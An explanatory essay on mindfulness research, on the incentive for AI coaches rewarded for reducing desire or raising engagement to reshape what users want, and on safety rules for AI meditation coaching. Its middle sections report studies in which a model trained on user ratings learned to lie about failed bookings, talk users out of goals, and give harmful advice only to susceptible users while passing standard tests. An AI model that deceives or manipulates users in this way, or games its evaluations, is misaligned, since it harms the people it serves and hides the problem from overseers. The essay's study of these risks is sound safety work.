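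These experiments measured guilt, intentions and imaginary gifts soon after one session. Someone might forget to apologize that afternoon and do it the next week. Less guilt can also be an improvement, since some people torment themselves over trivial mistakes.

### Helping strangers

Whether meditation makes people more or less helpful in general may depend on how they see themselves. *Minding Your Own Business?*, by Michael Poulin and colleagues, reports two experiments, which University at Buffalo's *Mindfulness can make you selfish* (2021) describes in more detail. In the first, 366 people answered questions about whether they thought of themselves mainly as separate individuals or in terms of their relationships. They then received mindfulness instruction or did a mind-wandering exercise, and heard about a chance to stuff envelopes for a charity. Mindfulness made people less helpful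 if they saw themselves as more independent, and more helpful if they saw themselves as more interdependent.

The second experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers influenced how people saw themselves instead of only measuring it. A short exercise led 325 people to think of themselves as either independent or interdependent. After mindfulness instruction, those in the independent group were 33% less likely to volunteer to talk with potential donors online, and those in the interdependent group were 40% more likely. If 30% would otherwise have volunteered, for example, the rates would be about 20% and 42%.

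It isn't entirely clear what those percentages compare. The university describes them as effects of mindfulness, whereas the Association for Psychological Science's *When “Om” Sounds Like “I’m”* presents them as differences among people who had meditated. The direction of the difference is the same in both.

*Trait Mindfulness and Prosocial Behavior*, a follow-up by Poulin, Ministero and colleagues, studied mindfulness as a lasting trait. The researchers gave 149 students a chance to stuff envelopes for a charity that helps poor people. More mindful students didn't stuff significantly more envelopes overall, but they did among those who identified strongly with the groups they belonged to. Mindfulness didn't significantly predict whether students agreed to help in any of the analyses. The study fits the earlier pattern, but the researchers didn't assign students to be mindful and hadn't preregistered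 their analyses.

Other results are mixed. Schindler and Pfattheicher found in *When it really counts* that more mindful people were no more likely to choose to donate. But Hafenbrack cites an earlier paper of his own; according to its title, mindfulness increases prosocial behaviour.

*Higher mindfulness and lower self-absorption predict greater compassion within romantic relationships* offers the hypothesis that mindfulness brings people's behaviour closer to their existing priorities, which could reconcile some of these findings. People who care about others would then help more, and people who don't would feel freer to decline. The hypothesis would also explain why meditation reduced people's interest in anagrams but perhaps not in their own goals. The guilt experiments fit less well, since most people who feel guilty presumably care about having hurt someone.

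### When more detachment stops helping

Nearly all these experiments tested a single session of 15 minutes or less, whereas a coach might guide someone for years. In *Can Mindfulness Be Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Britton (2019) argues that more practice may not keep adding benefit. She points out that very few psychological processes are good for people in unlimited amounts. Most follow an inverted U, in which benefits rise to a peak and then turn into harms.

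Britton reviewed several processes that mindfulness training is supposed to strengthen, including acceptance and decentering (the ability to step back from one's thoughts and feelings). She found signs that these can stop helping or do harm under some conditions. More distance would probably help someone who believes every self-critical thought, but not someone who already watches her own life as if it were happening to another person.

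An inverted U could also explain why mindfulness trials have good, neutral and bad results. If half the participants are below the peak and half are above it, the same course could help the first half and harm the second, and the average would show no effect.

The argument is plausible, but her review proposes a research agenda and doesn't establish how much practice is too much. The peak could easily differ between practices and between people. To find it, researchers would have to assign people to different amounts of practice over months and separately measure their cravings, their goals and their willingness to help others.

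## What would an AI system do if it were rewarded for reducing desire?

An AI system rewarded for reducing desire would often score better by talking its user out of a goal than by helping her achieve it, because people can usually drop a goal faster than they can reach it. The system would also score well if she stopped mentioning her goals or became too numb to care about them. No deployed system is known to work this way, so the evidence comes from a mathematical model, experiments with simulated users, and a few studies of how chatbots affect people. This evidence suggests that systems rewarded for satisfaction or engagement can also gain by changing what people want.

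Making users detached is different from making the AI system itself detached. *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the latter, by building Buddhist-inspired principles such as mindfulness and boundless care into AI systems to make them safer. This needn't weaken anyone's desires.

### A model in which people change

Developers usually train AI systems as if a person's preferences stayed the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. At each time step $t$ in its model, the world is in state $s_t$ and the person is in a *cognitive state* $\theta_t$, which includes everything that affects how they judge what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and mood. The system then takes an action $a_t$, which can change the world, the person or both.

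Each cognitive state has its own reward function, $R_\theta$, which scores the system's actions. A person can therefore rate the same action low before the system changes them and high afterwards.

To decide whether a system has changed someone, Carroll and colleagues compare it with a system that does nothing. Write $\pi$ for the system's strategy and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ for inaction. The strategy influences the person if it alters how likely they are to pass through particular cognitive states:

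$$P(\theta_0, \theta_1, \ldots \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \theta_1, \ldots \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every strategy that maximises it influences the person in this sense. The system doesn't need to intend to influence anyone. If changing people raises the score, training will tend to favour strategies that change them.

A situation has *normative ambiguity* if no single strategy is best according to every self the person could become. (A "self" here is just the person in one cognitive state.) In symbols, no $\pi$ maximises

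$$E_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big]$$

for every $\theta$ that the person could reach.

In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he scores this at −100 each time, but once he becomes a conspiracy theorist he scores it at +100. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step and plans at least three steps ahead, its best strategy is to convert him.

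### Five goals in five weeks

Suppose the accountant has five unmet goals: becoming a manager, finishing her tax course, running ten kilometres, learning to swim and making up with her sister. An AI coach has five weeks and three strategies. It can help her achieve one goal every two weeks. It can coach her toward detachment, so that she gives up one goal a week. Or it can do nothing, which leaves her goals as they are. The numbers are invented, but giving up on a ten-kilometre run does take less time than training for one.

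The table shows how many unmet goals she has at the end of each week.

| Strategy | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Helping | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 19 |
| Coaching | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

If an AI system is rewarded for keeping a user's total desire low, coaching the user toward detachment easily scores better than helping them achieve their goals. Helping would match coaching only if it achieved a goal every week. It could also raise the total, because a user who becomes a manager may form new goals, and each would count against the system. For the same reason, the system would score better if it didn't mention a vacancy at another firm.

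Whether the accountant would approve depends on whether we use her values from before or after the coaching. At first, she scores each goal achieved as +1 and each goal abandoned as −1. Coaching makes her detached, and she then scores each week of striving as −1 and each goal let go as +1.

| Strategy | Starting self | Detached self |
|---|---|---|
| Helping | +2 | −5 |
| Coaching | −5 | +5 |
| Inaction | 0 | 0 |

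The detached self scores helping at −5 because it involves five weeks of striving. Both selves score inaction at 0 because, in this example, she neither strives nor gives anything up when left alone.

Rewarding the coach for reducing desire creates an influence incentive, because its best strategy turns the person into someone she wouldn't otherwise have become. The situation is also normatively ambiguous, because her starting self would most prefer help and her detached self would most prefer coaching. Each self would rather the coach did nothing than follow the other's preferred strategy, so inaction is the only option acceptable to both.

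A mixture of helping and coaching doesn't solve this. Suppose the coach helps her achieve $m$ goals and dissolves $n$ others. The starting self scores this at $m - n$. The detached self scores it at $n - 2m$, since each achievement takes two weeks of striving. For neither score to be negative, $n$ must be at most $m$ and at least $2m$, which is possible only if $m$ and $n$ are both zero.

### Which self should judge?

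A developer might stop counting goals and instead reward the system according to the accountant's judgement. But her judgement changes, so the developer has to choose which of her judgements to use. The table applies four of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. It assumes that one week of coaching makes her detached.

| Objective | Helping | Coaching | Inaction | Best strategy |
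|---|---|---|---|---|
| The starting self judges everything | +2 | −5 | 0 | Helping |
| The final self judges everything | +2 | +5 | 0 | Coaching |
| Whoever she is each week judges that week | +2 | +3 | 0 | Coaching |
| No self may prefer inaction | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed | Inaction |

Using the starting self's judgement gives a sensible answer here, but it disregards any later change of mind. Suppose in week three, after a long talk with a friend, she decides she doesn't want to manage people. A system that still served her starting self would keep pushing her toward the promotion. If she had started out detached because she was depressed, the same objective would reward the system for keeping her that way.

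A person might not like getting what they originally wanted. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial ambition would urge him to become a poet and then keep him at it, however miserable he was.

The final self's judgement may be better informed, because people often understand their choices better in hindsight, but using it lets the system shape the person who judges it. The accountant rates coaching +5 after it has made her detached, but rates helping only +2 if she still cares about her goals. Looking only one week ahead doesn't solve this problem. If coaching has made her detached by Sunday and the developer asks her then, it scores +1, while helping scores 0 because she hasn't achieved anything yet.

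The real-time objective scores each week by what she wants that week, so it rewards a system for changing her quickly. Coaching loses a point in the first week, while she still wants her goals, and gains a point in each of the other four, for a total of +3. If she took two weeks to become detached, the total would be only +1, and helping would score higher.

Planning further ahead can make things worse. Suppose she forms a new goal whenever she achieves or drops one. Once she is detached, coaching earns a point a week, while helping earns half a point a week on average. Even if detachment took two weeks, coaching would be ahead from the ninth week on. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simplified case with two selves, where the person can't return to the first after becoming the second. If the long-run average score after the change is higher than anything the system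 could achieve without the change, a system that plans far enough ahead will have an influence incentive.

The most cautious objective allows only strategies that are *unambiguously desirable*, meaning that every self considers them at least as good as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \text{ for every } \theta$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the total score that a self expects to give. This rule protects every self from harm, but Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it may leave the system with nothing to do. In the accountant's case, the rule also prevents the coach from helping with her promotion because her detached self would object, even though that self will exist only if the coach creates her.

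The cautious rule also depends on what would happen without the coach. Suppose she would have worked on her goals every week anyway and achieved just one of them. Inaction would then get +1 from the starting self and −5 from the detached self. Helping gets +2 and −5, so neither self would prefer inaction. The rule would therefore allow the coach to help, though nobody knows these numbers for a real person.

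The other four objectives have similar flaws. One covers only the next step. Two rely on how the person would have developed without the system, so they don't reward the system for helping people develop in better ways. The last uses whichever reward function the system's makers consider correct. A count of unmet goals is close to this last objective, because it imposes on the accountant a view of her good that she didn't start with.

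### The same numbers, opposite verdicts

Carroll and colleagues argue that better mathematics may not be able to identify the right objective, and they give a second example to show why. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to bother her. If it gets her to exercise anyway, she feels energised and wants it to nudge her in future, even when she is tired. The scores are exactly the same as Bob's, yet many people who would condemn the system for converting Bob would approve of the trainer, or at least hesitate to condemn it.

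Coaching toward detachment can resemble either case. Suppose the accountant had five cigarette cravings she wanted to lose, instead of five goals. Her starting self and her detached self would both give +1 for each craving lost, so coaching would score +5 with both and be unambiguously desirable. The model is therefore not a reason to object to all coaching, but an objective that counts cravings and ambitions alike can't distinguish cases where her two selves agree from cases where they disagree.

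As Carroll and colleagues note, their model also can't directly express people's preferences about how they change. The accountant might be happy to lose her ambition through her own reflection but furious if a chatbot persuaded her out of it.

### Satisfaction and engagement create the same problem

Existing AI systems have objectives much like these. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time use something like the real-time objective. In standard chatbot training, people compare finished answers. This is more like using the final self's judgement, because a flattering or persuasive answer can change the person before they rate it.

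In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a language model learns from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They trained a small model, which had behaved well in nearly all their tests, on ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when a user wanted encouragement.

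Another of their tests comes close to desire reduction. Simulated users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. The users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to make users doubt whether they wanted to go, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

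Williams and colleagues then used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The model stopped lying but started talking users out of the booking. When it couldn't give people what they wanted, getting them to want it less was a good way to avoid a bad rating, even though nobody had rewarded it for reducing desire.

When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to identify them from details about their character and gave harmful advice only to them. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before. If an AI coach did this, a developer who read one conversation from each of 100 randomly chosen users would have a 13% chance of seeing none from the affected 2%.

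When Williams and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. That justification would be more plausible from an AI coach trained to reduce desire, because detachment does help some people.

These experiments don't show how many real people would reward bad advice, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond. The researchers found similar behaviour in other models, but all of these are small and old by current standards, the largest having 27 billion parameters. A current model might be better at recognising harm or at hiding it.

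A system rewarded for engagement would be more likely to create wants than to remove them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of a language model that did more or less to build a relationship with them. Participants talked to the model every weekday for four weeks.

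In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to four points. But people's sadness when conversations ended grew over the month, and grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of the increase came in the final week, so some of it may have been ordinary regret about losing access. Four weeks of use brought no detectable benefit to people's mental or social health.

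People in this trial seem to have wanted the conversations more while enjoying them less. The trial shows that a developer who relied on early ratings would overestimate how much people would like the system a month later. It doesn't show that engagement training produces the model's behaviour, because the researchers set that behaviour directly instead of rewarding the model for engagement.

### Can chatbots change what people value?

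An incentive to influence people matters only if the system can change them. Researchers have recently tested this with real users. They measured values and moral judgements, but none checked whether people had given up a goal.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics.

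When someone had judged an act harshly, the first chatbot argued for leniency. The average rating of these acts fell from 7.5 to 7.0, then to 6.8 two weeks later. When someone had judged an act mildly, it argued for strictness, and the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, then to 4.7 two weeks later. People found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing.

One weakness is that the persuasive chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, where extreme answers tend to drift anyway when people answer a question twice. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. But the control ratings averaged about 5.5 to begin with, so they had little room to drift, and comparing the two sets of ratings can't show whether drift explains the change.

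Chatbots can also shift people's priorities without being told to. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 US adults to write advice on three real dilemmas that people had posted online, and then to fill in a questionnaire about their own values. In one dilemma, someone had to choose between a better job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live.

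Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text. The chatbots had instructions not to recommend a decision or promote any values. Even so, participants who talked to them shifted toward personal interests, and away from social ones, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations compared with those who only read. By the next task, the difference had almost disappeared.

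The shift came mainly from people giving higher priority to self-enhancement values such as achievement. So a supposedly neutral chat seems to have made people briefly more ambitious, the opposite of a detachment coach's aim. The chats took about four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to think may explain some of the effect. How much people liked or trusted the chatbot didn't significantly predict how far their priorities moved, so a developer couldn't rely on user ratings to detect such a shift.

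The two experiments differed in many ways, but comparing them suggests that persuasion lasts longer when a system has a target. A coach rewarded for reducing desire would have one, and it could also talk to the same person every day. There is little evidence so far on the effects of daily contact. *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who asked a language model for advice on five consecutive days. Repeated use explained most of the changes in how people related to the model, although personalisation also affected how they sought advice and shared information.

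Training methods are getting better at adapting to changes in users' preferences. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that trains a model directly on its conversations. When a user's preferences reverse, the model unlearns the old ones and adopts the new. This is useful if the accountant changed her mind about the promotion on her own. But if the model talked her out of wanting it, the same method would train the model to serve her new indifference.

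### How measures of desire fail

The five-goal example assumed that the coach could count the accountant's goals. A real system would need a *proxy*, something it can observe that usually goes along with what its makers care about. It might ask her each week how much she wants things, count how often she asks for help with a goal, or give her a questionnaire on non-attachment. The table shows how the first two proxies might change under five different outcomes.

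| What happened | Her ratings of desire | Her requests for help |
|---|---|---|
| She got the promotion | Fall | Fall |
| She thought it over and chose a quieter life | Fall | Fall |
| She learned what the coach likes to hear | Fall | May fall |
| She gave up on the coach and asked a friend | No data | Fall to zero |
| She grew numb | Fall | Fall |

Only the first two outcomes are clearly good, but a system rewarded for falling ratings would treat all five as successes unless its makers had decided how to handle missing ratings.

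The accountant's ratings can fall because she has learned how to answer. If the coach responds warmly whenever she reports wanting less, she may report it more often without feeling any different. She may also adopt the coach's wording. Rahman and colleagues found that people's written advice shared more words and ideas with their own chatbot conversation than with someone else's conversation about the same dilemma. A user who writes that she is "letting go" might be repeating her coach's phrase.

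Counting requests for help is worse, because the system can reduce them by being unhelpful. If it answers her questions about job applications with vague remarks about impermanence, she will stop asking. She may want the promotion just as much and have found better advice elsewhere. But if she discusses her ambitions only with the coach, discouraging her requests could weaken those ambitions too.

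Numbness is the most dangerous case, because the person's honest answers point to the wrong conclusion. Someone with severe depression may want almost nothing, and so may a meditator who has begun to dissociate. Both would score well on a measure of desire. The meditator might also report little distress, so adding a distress score wouldn't reliably catch the problem.

A questionnaire can work well in research and still fail as a reward. When scientists give a non-attachment scale to experienced meditators, nobody is looking for the fastest way to raise the score, but training a model on that score is a search for the fastest way. If the accountant needs a year of practice to gain real peace of mind but only a week to learn which answers score well, the training will favour a coach that teaches her the answers.

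## What would protect users during practice?

Any AI meditation coach should start people on short sessions, ask specific questions after each one, and stop the practice when the answers are worrying. These safeguards mostly come from people who teach or study meditation, and researchers have hardly tested them in AI systems. As of December 2026, US and EU law requires few of them from an AI coach sold for relaxation.

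### Telling people what can go wrong

Before the first session, a coach should tell people that roughly one in ten meditators report some impairment, that about one in a hundred report impairment lasting a month or more, and that they can stop whenever they like. Britton, whose safety research is the basis for much of this advice, compares mindfulness to aspirin in Brown University's account of her work. Daily aspirin causes stomach bleeding in some people, but doctors can still recommend it sensibly because they know the risk.

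The coach should also explain what it can't do. Woebot, an earlier mental health chatbot, repeatedly told users that it was a robot, that it wasn't a crisis service, and that no human would read their messages in real time. Its founder, Alison Darcy, describes this in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences report, where she calls misunderstandings about a service a central safety issue.

People should agree to these points separately from the terms of use, which few read. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which governs AI in therapy, sets a good standard. Under the Act, when a therapist wants to use AI on recorded sessions, a client's acceptance of broad terms of use doesn't count as consent.

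Researchers haven't shown that such warnings prevent harm, and the warnings could cause some. People may feel panicky because they were told to expect it (the nocebo effect again), or put up with too much distress because they have read that it is normal. A good warning therefore separates what people can expect, such as boredom or a wandering mind, from what should make them stop, such as feeling unreal or going without sleep.

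### Asking about psychosis, mania, trauma and suicide

Teachers of mindfulness-based stress reduction usually find out about people's mental health before a course. The standards of practice from the University of Massachusetts, where the course began, list suicidality, psychosis and post-traumatic stress among the grounds for exclusion, but let teachers make exceptions. Researchers also screen participants. Beloborodova and colleagues, for example, excluded people with a history of psychosis or mania from their adult sample.

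An AI coach should ask users whether they have ever had psychosis or mania (a spell of abnormally high energy and little need for sleep), whether past trauma still troubles them, and whether they are thinking about suicide now. It shouldn't ask them to describe the trauma, because a yes is enough reason to change the practice. The answer about suicide goes out of date quickly, so the coach should ask again whenever a user seems to be getting worse.

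These questions will miss some people. Someone having a first manic episode has no history to report, some people won't know that what happened to them is called "psychosis", and others will lie because they want to use the app. The answers are also highly sensitive data, which the developer has to protect.

A general score for the risk of distress would be a poor substitute. By the earlier calculation, a questionnaire that predicted distress as well as Simonsson and colleagues' model did would flag more than a third of users and still miss almost a third of those who became distressed. Two of the model's strongest predictors were being Black and being transgender. An app that used such a score to turn people away would be excluding them partly because of their race or gender identity, even though the model predicted distress in people who were only browsing the internet.

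### Exclusion or adapted practice

Distressed people are more likely to report trouble when they meditate, but they also have the most to gain. Suppose 1,000 people with raised anxiety or depression want to use a coach. If it works about as well as the apps in Linardon and colleagues' meta-analysis, about 70 people who wouldn't otherwise improve will do so. If 3% report impairment, as in the adult Healthy Minds sample, and meditation causes half of those cases (a guess, and probably a high one for short sessions), then meditation will impair 15 people, most of them briefly. Refusing all 1,000 would prevent those 15 cases, but it would also prevent about 70 people from improving.

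The balance of risk and benefit looks different for people with psychosis or mania. The harm can be severe and lasting, and the trials that might have measured the benefit of self-guided apps often left these people out. Psychosis alone doesn't rule out meditation, since the programmes that Solomonova and colleagues describe teach people with psychosis in short sessions. But because those courses are adapted for them, they are poor evidence for letting a chatbot teach the same people unsupervised.

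I think the best rule is therefore

 narrow exclusion and generous adaptation. A coach should not guide meditation for anyone who is currently suicidal, psychotic or manic, and should help them reach a person instead. Someone with a history of psychosis or mania should practise only if a clinician who knows them agrees. Everyone else can start, with shorter sessions and closer checks for people who report trauma or serious distress.

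Turning users away also protects them less than it seems to, because they can find a free 40-minute recording in under a minute, and it will include no follow-up on how they are afterwards.

### A low starting dose

The best evidence on session length comes from Simonsson and colleagues' trial. Its results imply that about 3.4% of people reported distress after five minutes and 4.8% after ten, although these figures include the people who used the internet.

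The figures don't show that splitting ten minutes into two sessions is safer. If each five-minute session carried an independent 3.4% risk of distress, about 6.7% of people would be distressed in at least one of the two. The real figure would probably be lower, since the same people would tend to have trouble both times. A coach should therefore limit total practice per day as well as the length of each session, because a limit on session length alone would still let a beginner do eight short sessions in a day.

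Users could reasonably start with five minutes once a day for two weeks, with small increases after that if their checks have shown no problems. Nobody has tested this schedule. The program should also leave out insight practices that take apart the sense of self until a user has some experience. Users could choose a male or female narrator, since Simonsson and colleagues compared the two and found no significant difference in distress.

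Starting with short sessions slows progress. One estimate is that people need about 160 hours of practice for a clinically significant improvement, which would take more than five years at five minutes a day. That is a reason to let people lengthen their sessions over time, but it doesn't justify starting them on long ones before anyone knows how they react.

### A short check after each session

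Checks on users could follow the private interview in Britton's study, which had 44 specific questions. Brown University reports that experiences that impaired people tended to involve too much arousal, such as feeling anxious or overstimulated, or too little, such as feeling emotionally flat or disconnected. Asking only about anxiety would miss the experiences with too little arousal.

Forty-four questions after a five-minute session would drive everyone away. A coach could ask four:

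- Did you feel panicky, frightened or wired, during the session or since the last one?
- Have you felt unreal, numb or cut off from people?
- How did you sleep last night?
- Has any of this made it harder to do something you needed to do?

The last question is there because an experience can feel pleasant and still impair someone, and dissociation is the clearest example. Britton separates how an experience feels from how it affects a person's life.

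Britton also recommends that someone other than the teacher ask the questions, since people like to please their teachers. An AI coach acts as the teacher, and users may have grown fond of it. The questions should therefore appear on a plain screen outside the conversation, before the coach writes anything warm about the session. People who stop using the app should get the same questions once, a week later, with no invitation to come back. Otherwise the developer won't hear from users who left because they felt worse.

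Such checks take only a few seconds, but they may prompt some people to worry about normal feelings, and they will produce many false alarms. If 3% of harmless sessions led to a worrying answer, independently of one another, about 60% of users would trigger at least one false alarm in 30 harmless sessions. The coach's response therefore has to depend on how serious the answer is.

### Rules for pausing or changing practice

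Human teachers judge a difficulty partly by how long it lasts, whether the student can control it and whether the student can still function. An AI coach can turn those criteria into rules like those below. The thresholds are illustrative, and researchers would need to test them.

| What the user reports | What the coach does |
|---|---|
| Boredom, restlessness or unease that ends with the session | Continues, and offers a shorter session or another focus |
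| Anxiety or upset that lasts into the day | Pauses until it has passed, then halves the session length |
| Feeling unreal, numb or cut off, even if it is pleasant | Stops at once, and doesn't resume while the feeling lasts |
| Hardly sleeping but full of energy, or a sudden belief in a special mission | Stops, and urges the user to see a doctor that day |
| Suicidal thoughts, or hearing or seeing things that others don't | Stops, and connects the user with a crisis service or emergency care |

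The third row differs from what many meditators learn. Teachers often tell students to accept an experience and stop treating it as a problem, which is good advice for a minor discomfort such as an itch. But Britton told Brown University that "when it comes to dissociation, this approach isn't going to work". Her study found an association between dissociation and lasting impairment, though it didn't test whether stopping early prevents that impairment. Still, Tricycle described several meditators in crisis who improved when they practised less, and missing a few sessions does little harm.

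Stopping the practice at every sign of distress would be too cautious. Britton points out that reliving a trauma may be healing for one person and destabilising for another. Many people in her study who reported adverse effects also became less depressed. This is why the response in the second row is only to pause the practice.

Ordinary software should enforce these rules, because a language model could make exceptions, either on its own or when a user pushes for them. Boit and Patil propose this kind of design in *A Prompt Engineering Framework for Large Language Model–Based Mental Health Chatbots*. One component checks the user's message for signs of risk before the chatbot replies, another filters the reply, and therapists oversee the system. The paper describes the design and a plan for testing it, so it isn't yet evidence that the layers work. The rules should also switch off reminders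 during a pause, since a notification about a broken streak would undermine the advice to rest.

### Grounding

Grounding means turning attention away from inner experience and toward ordinary surroundings. In *Trauma-Sensitive Mindfulness* (2018), the educator David Treleaven advises teachers to let students open their eyes, move around, or focus on something other than the breath when the breath upsets them. His advice draws largely on clinical experience with trauma. Some students in Beloborodova and colleagues' study found similar methods on their own, but the study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much this helped.

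Grounding takes little effort and is unlikely to hurt anyone. The main danger is that a meditation coach will offer more meditation and call it grounding. A ten-minute body scan with closed eyes is a poor choice for someone who feels detached from her body, and washing the dishes with the radio on would be better.

### Handing over to a person

An AI coach needs a way to bring in human help when it can't handle a user's problem, just as a meditation teacher can call a colleague or take a student to a doctor. During the trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, trained staff reviewed conversations and could step in, according to its developer, Nicholas Jacobson.

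Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discussed a hypothetical AI therapy device for people with major depression, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists. They were hesitant to recommend it without a clinician's oversight for higher-risk patients, including those at risk of suicide. This is expert opinion about therapy for a diagnosed illness, so it applies less directly to a beginner who wants to relax, but quite well to one whom meditation has made ill.

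Showing a phone number on a screen is a weak way to hand a user over to human help, because a frightened or numb person may not ring it. A better coach would offer a call from a trained person within a day and a short written summary that the user could show a doctor. If an app has 100,000 weekly users and 0.5% of them need a 20-minute call, the calls would take about 167 hours a week, or roughly five full-time staff. An app that can't afford this should tell users before they start and send them to outside services.

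### Reporting adverse experiences

The last safeguard is to count adverse effects carefully, which would protect later users. According to Brown University, a review of nearly 7,000 meditation studies found that fewer than 1% measured these effects, so a developer's counts would add a lot to what is known.

According to Darcy, Woebot's makers looked for safety problems in three places: messages from users, follow-up surveys, and transcripts in which software had detected worrying language. Staff judged how serious each event was and whether the chatbot might have caused it. The most serious had to be reported within 24 hours. A committee that included a paid outside physician met regularly to review events. In research settings, staff also labelled messages by hand to find out how many worrying ones the software missed.

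Darcy writes that more than 1.5 million people used Woebot and that the company detected no serious adverse events. Some must have occurred, because under the usual definition in clinical trials, any death or hospital stay counts, whatever its cause. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so among 1.5 million people who each used an app for one month, we would expect about 17 suicides even if the app had no effect. The company had probably not heard about the deaths and hospital stays among its users. A coach's makers should therefore publish how many people they asked and how many answered, along with the number of events.

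The main objection is cost. Darcy supports careful monitoring but warns that if it is too slow and expensive, companies may be tempted to act as if they were unregulated. A small meditation app could reasonably do without a standing committee, but it still needs a person to read the reports, because a model that reviews its own transcripts may repeat the misjudgement that caused the problem. The psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman similarly warns in the same report against a cycle in which AI systems evaluate themselves by AI standards.

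### The accountant feels unreal

Suppose the accountant who missed her promotion signs up for a coach with all these safeguards. She reads the warning, answers no to the opening questions, and does three five-minute sessions without trouble. After the fourth, she ticks "unreal, numb or cut off" on the check. She adds that her hands look as if they belong to someone else, that the feeling is rather peaceful, and that she no longer minds missing the promotion.

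Her answer triggers the rule in the third row of the table, so the app won't offer another session. The coach writes: "Thank you for telling me. Let's pause meditation for now. Some people feel unreal after meditating, and it often passes. It isn't a sign that you're doing well or badly, and you don't have to push through it." The coach doesn't congratulate her on her calm or suggest that she has learned something about the self. It also avoids alarming her, since fear could make the feeling worse.

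Then it asks questions, one at a time. Is it still happening? Does it fade when she moves around? Is she about to drive or cook? Has she been sleeping? Has she had alcohol, cannabis or a new medicine today? Is she having any thoughts of ending her life? Is she seeing or hearing anything that others don't?

She replies that the feeling is still there but fainter when she walks about, that she has slept normally, and that her answer to the other questions is no. She adds that she felt something similar for a few weeks after a car crash when she was nineteen. She hadn't mentioned the crash at the start because she didn't think of it as trauma. An opening questionnaire will often miss this kind of history, so the later checks matter.

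The coach suggests she turn on the lights, keep her eyes open, hold a cold glass and name a few things in the room, then ring a friend or make dinner. It advises her not to drive until the feeling has gone, and not to watch her breath to check whether it has. It gives her a number to call if she becomes frightened or has thoughts of suicide. "I can't tell what is causing this," it writes, "so if it's still there tomorrow, I'd like you to talk to a person about it." Then it ends the conversation, because discussing unreality with a chatbot for an hour is unlikely to help her feel more real.

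The next morning it asks one question. What happens next depends on her answer:

- *The feeling has gone.* The coach recommends at least a week without meditation and says that stopping for good is a perfectly sensible choice. If she later asks to try again, it offers three minutes of listening to sounds with her eyes open. If the feeling returns, it stops guiding her unless a clinician advises otherwise.
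- *The feeling is still there.* The coach arranges a call with a trained person and suggests that she see her doctor. It offers her a summary with the dates, the length of each session and what she reported.
- *She is worse, can't work, or seems to be losing touch with reality.* The coach directs her to urgent care and alerts the staff on duty, if she agreed to that when she signed up.

Meanwhile, the app stops sending reminders. It records that she felt unreal after her fourth session. It doesn't store her remark about the promotion as progress for later sessions to build on. Someone at the company reads the report within a day. If several users have felt unreal after the same script, the company withdraws it.

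No study has tested a conversation like this one. The questioning is probably the riskiest step, because each answer depends on her noticing and accurately reporting how she is, and dissociation makes that harder.

### Wellness products and medical devices

US law would require very little of this. The FDA decides whether a product is a medical device mainly by what its makers intend it for. Under the agency's *General Wellness* (2026) guidance, issued in January, claims to promote relaxation or manage stress are wellness claims, but a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder isn't. Makers may also say that a healthy habit "may help living well with" certain conditions. The FDA's examples include an app that coaches breathing and relaxation for people with migraine.

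The same coach could therefore be a wellness product if its makers advertise calm, and a medical device if they advertise treatment for anxiety. A law-firm summary on Mondaq lists products that guide meditation among the wellness products outside FDA regulation. The FDA says this status doesn't establish that a product is safe or effective.

A wellness product must also pose a low risk. The guidance's examples of risky products include lasers, implants and sunlamps, but it is unclear whether a chatbot that persuades a numb user to keep meditating would also count as risky.

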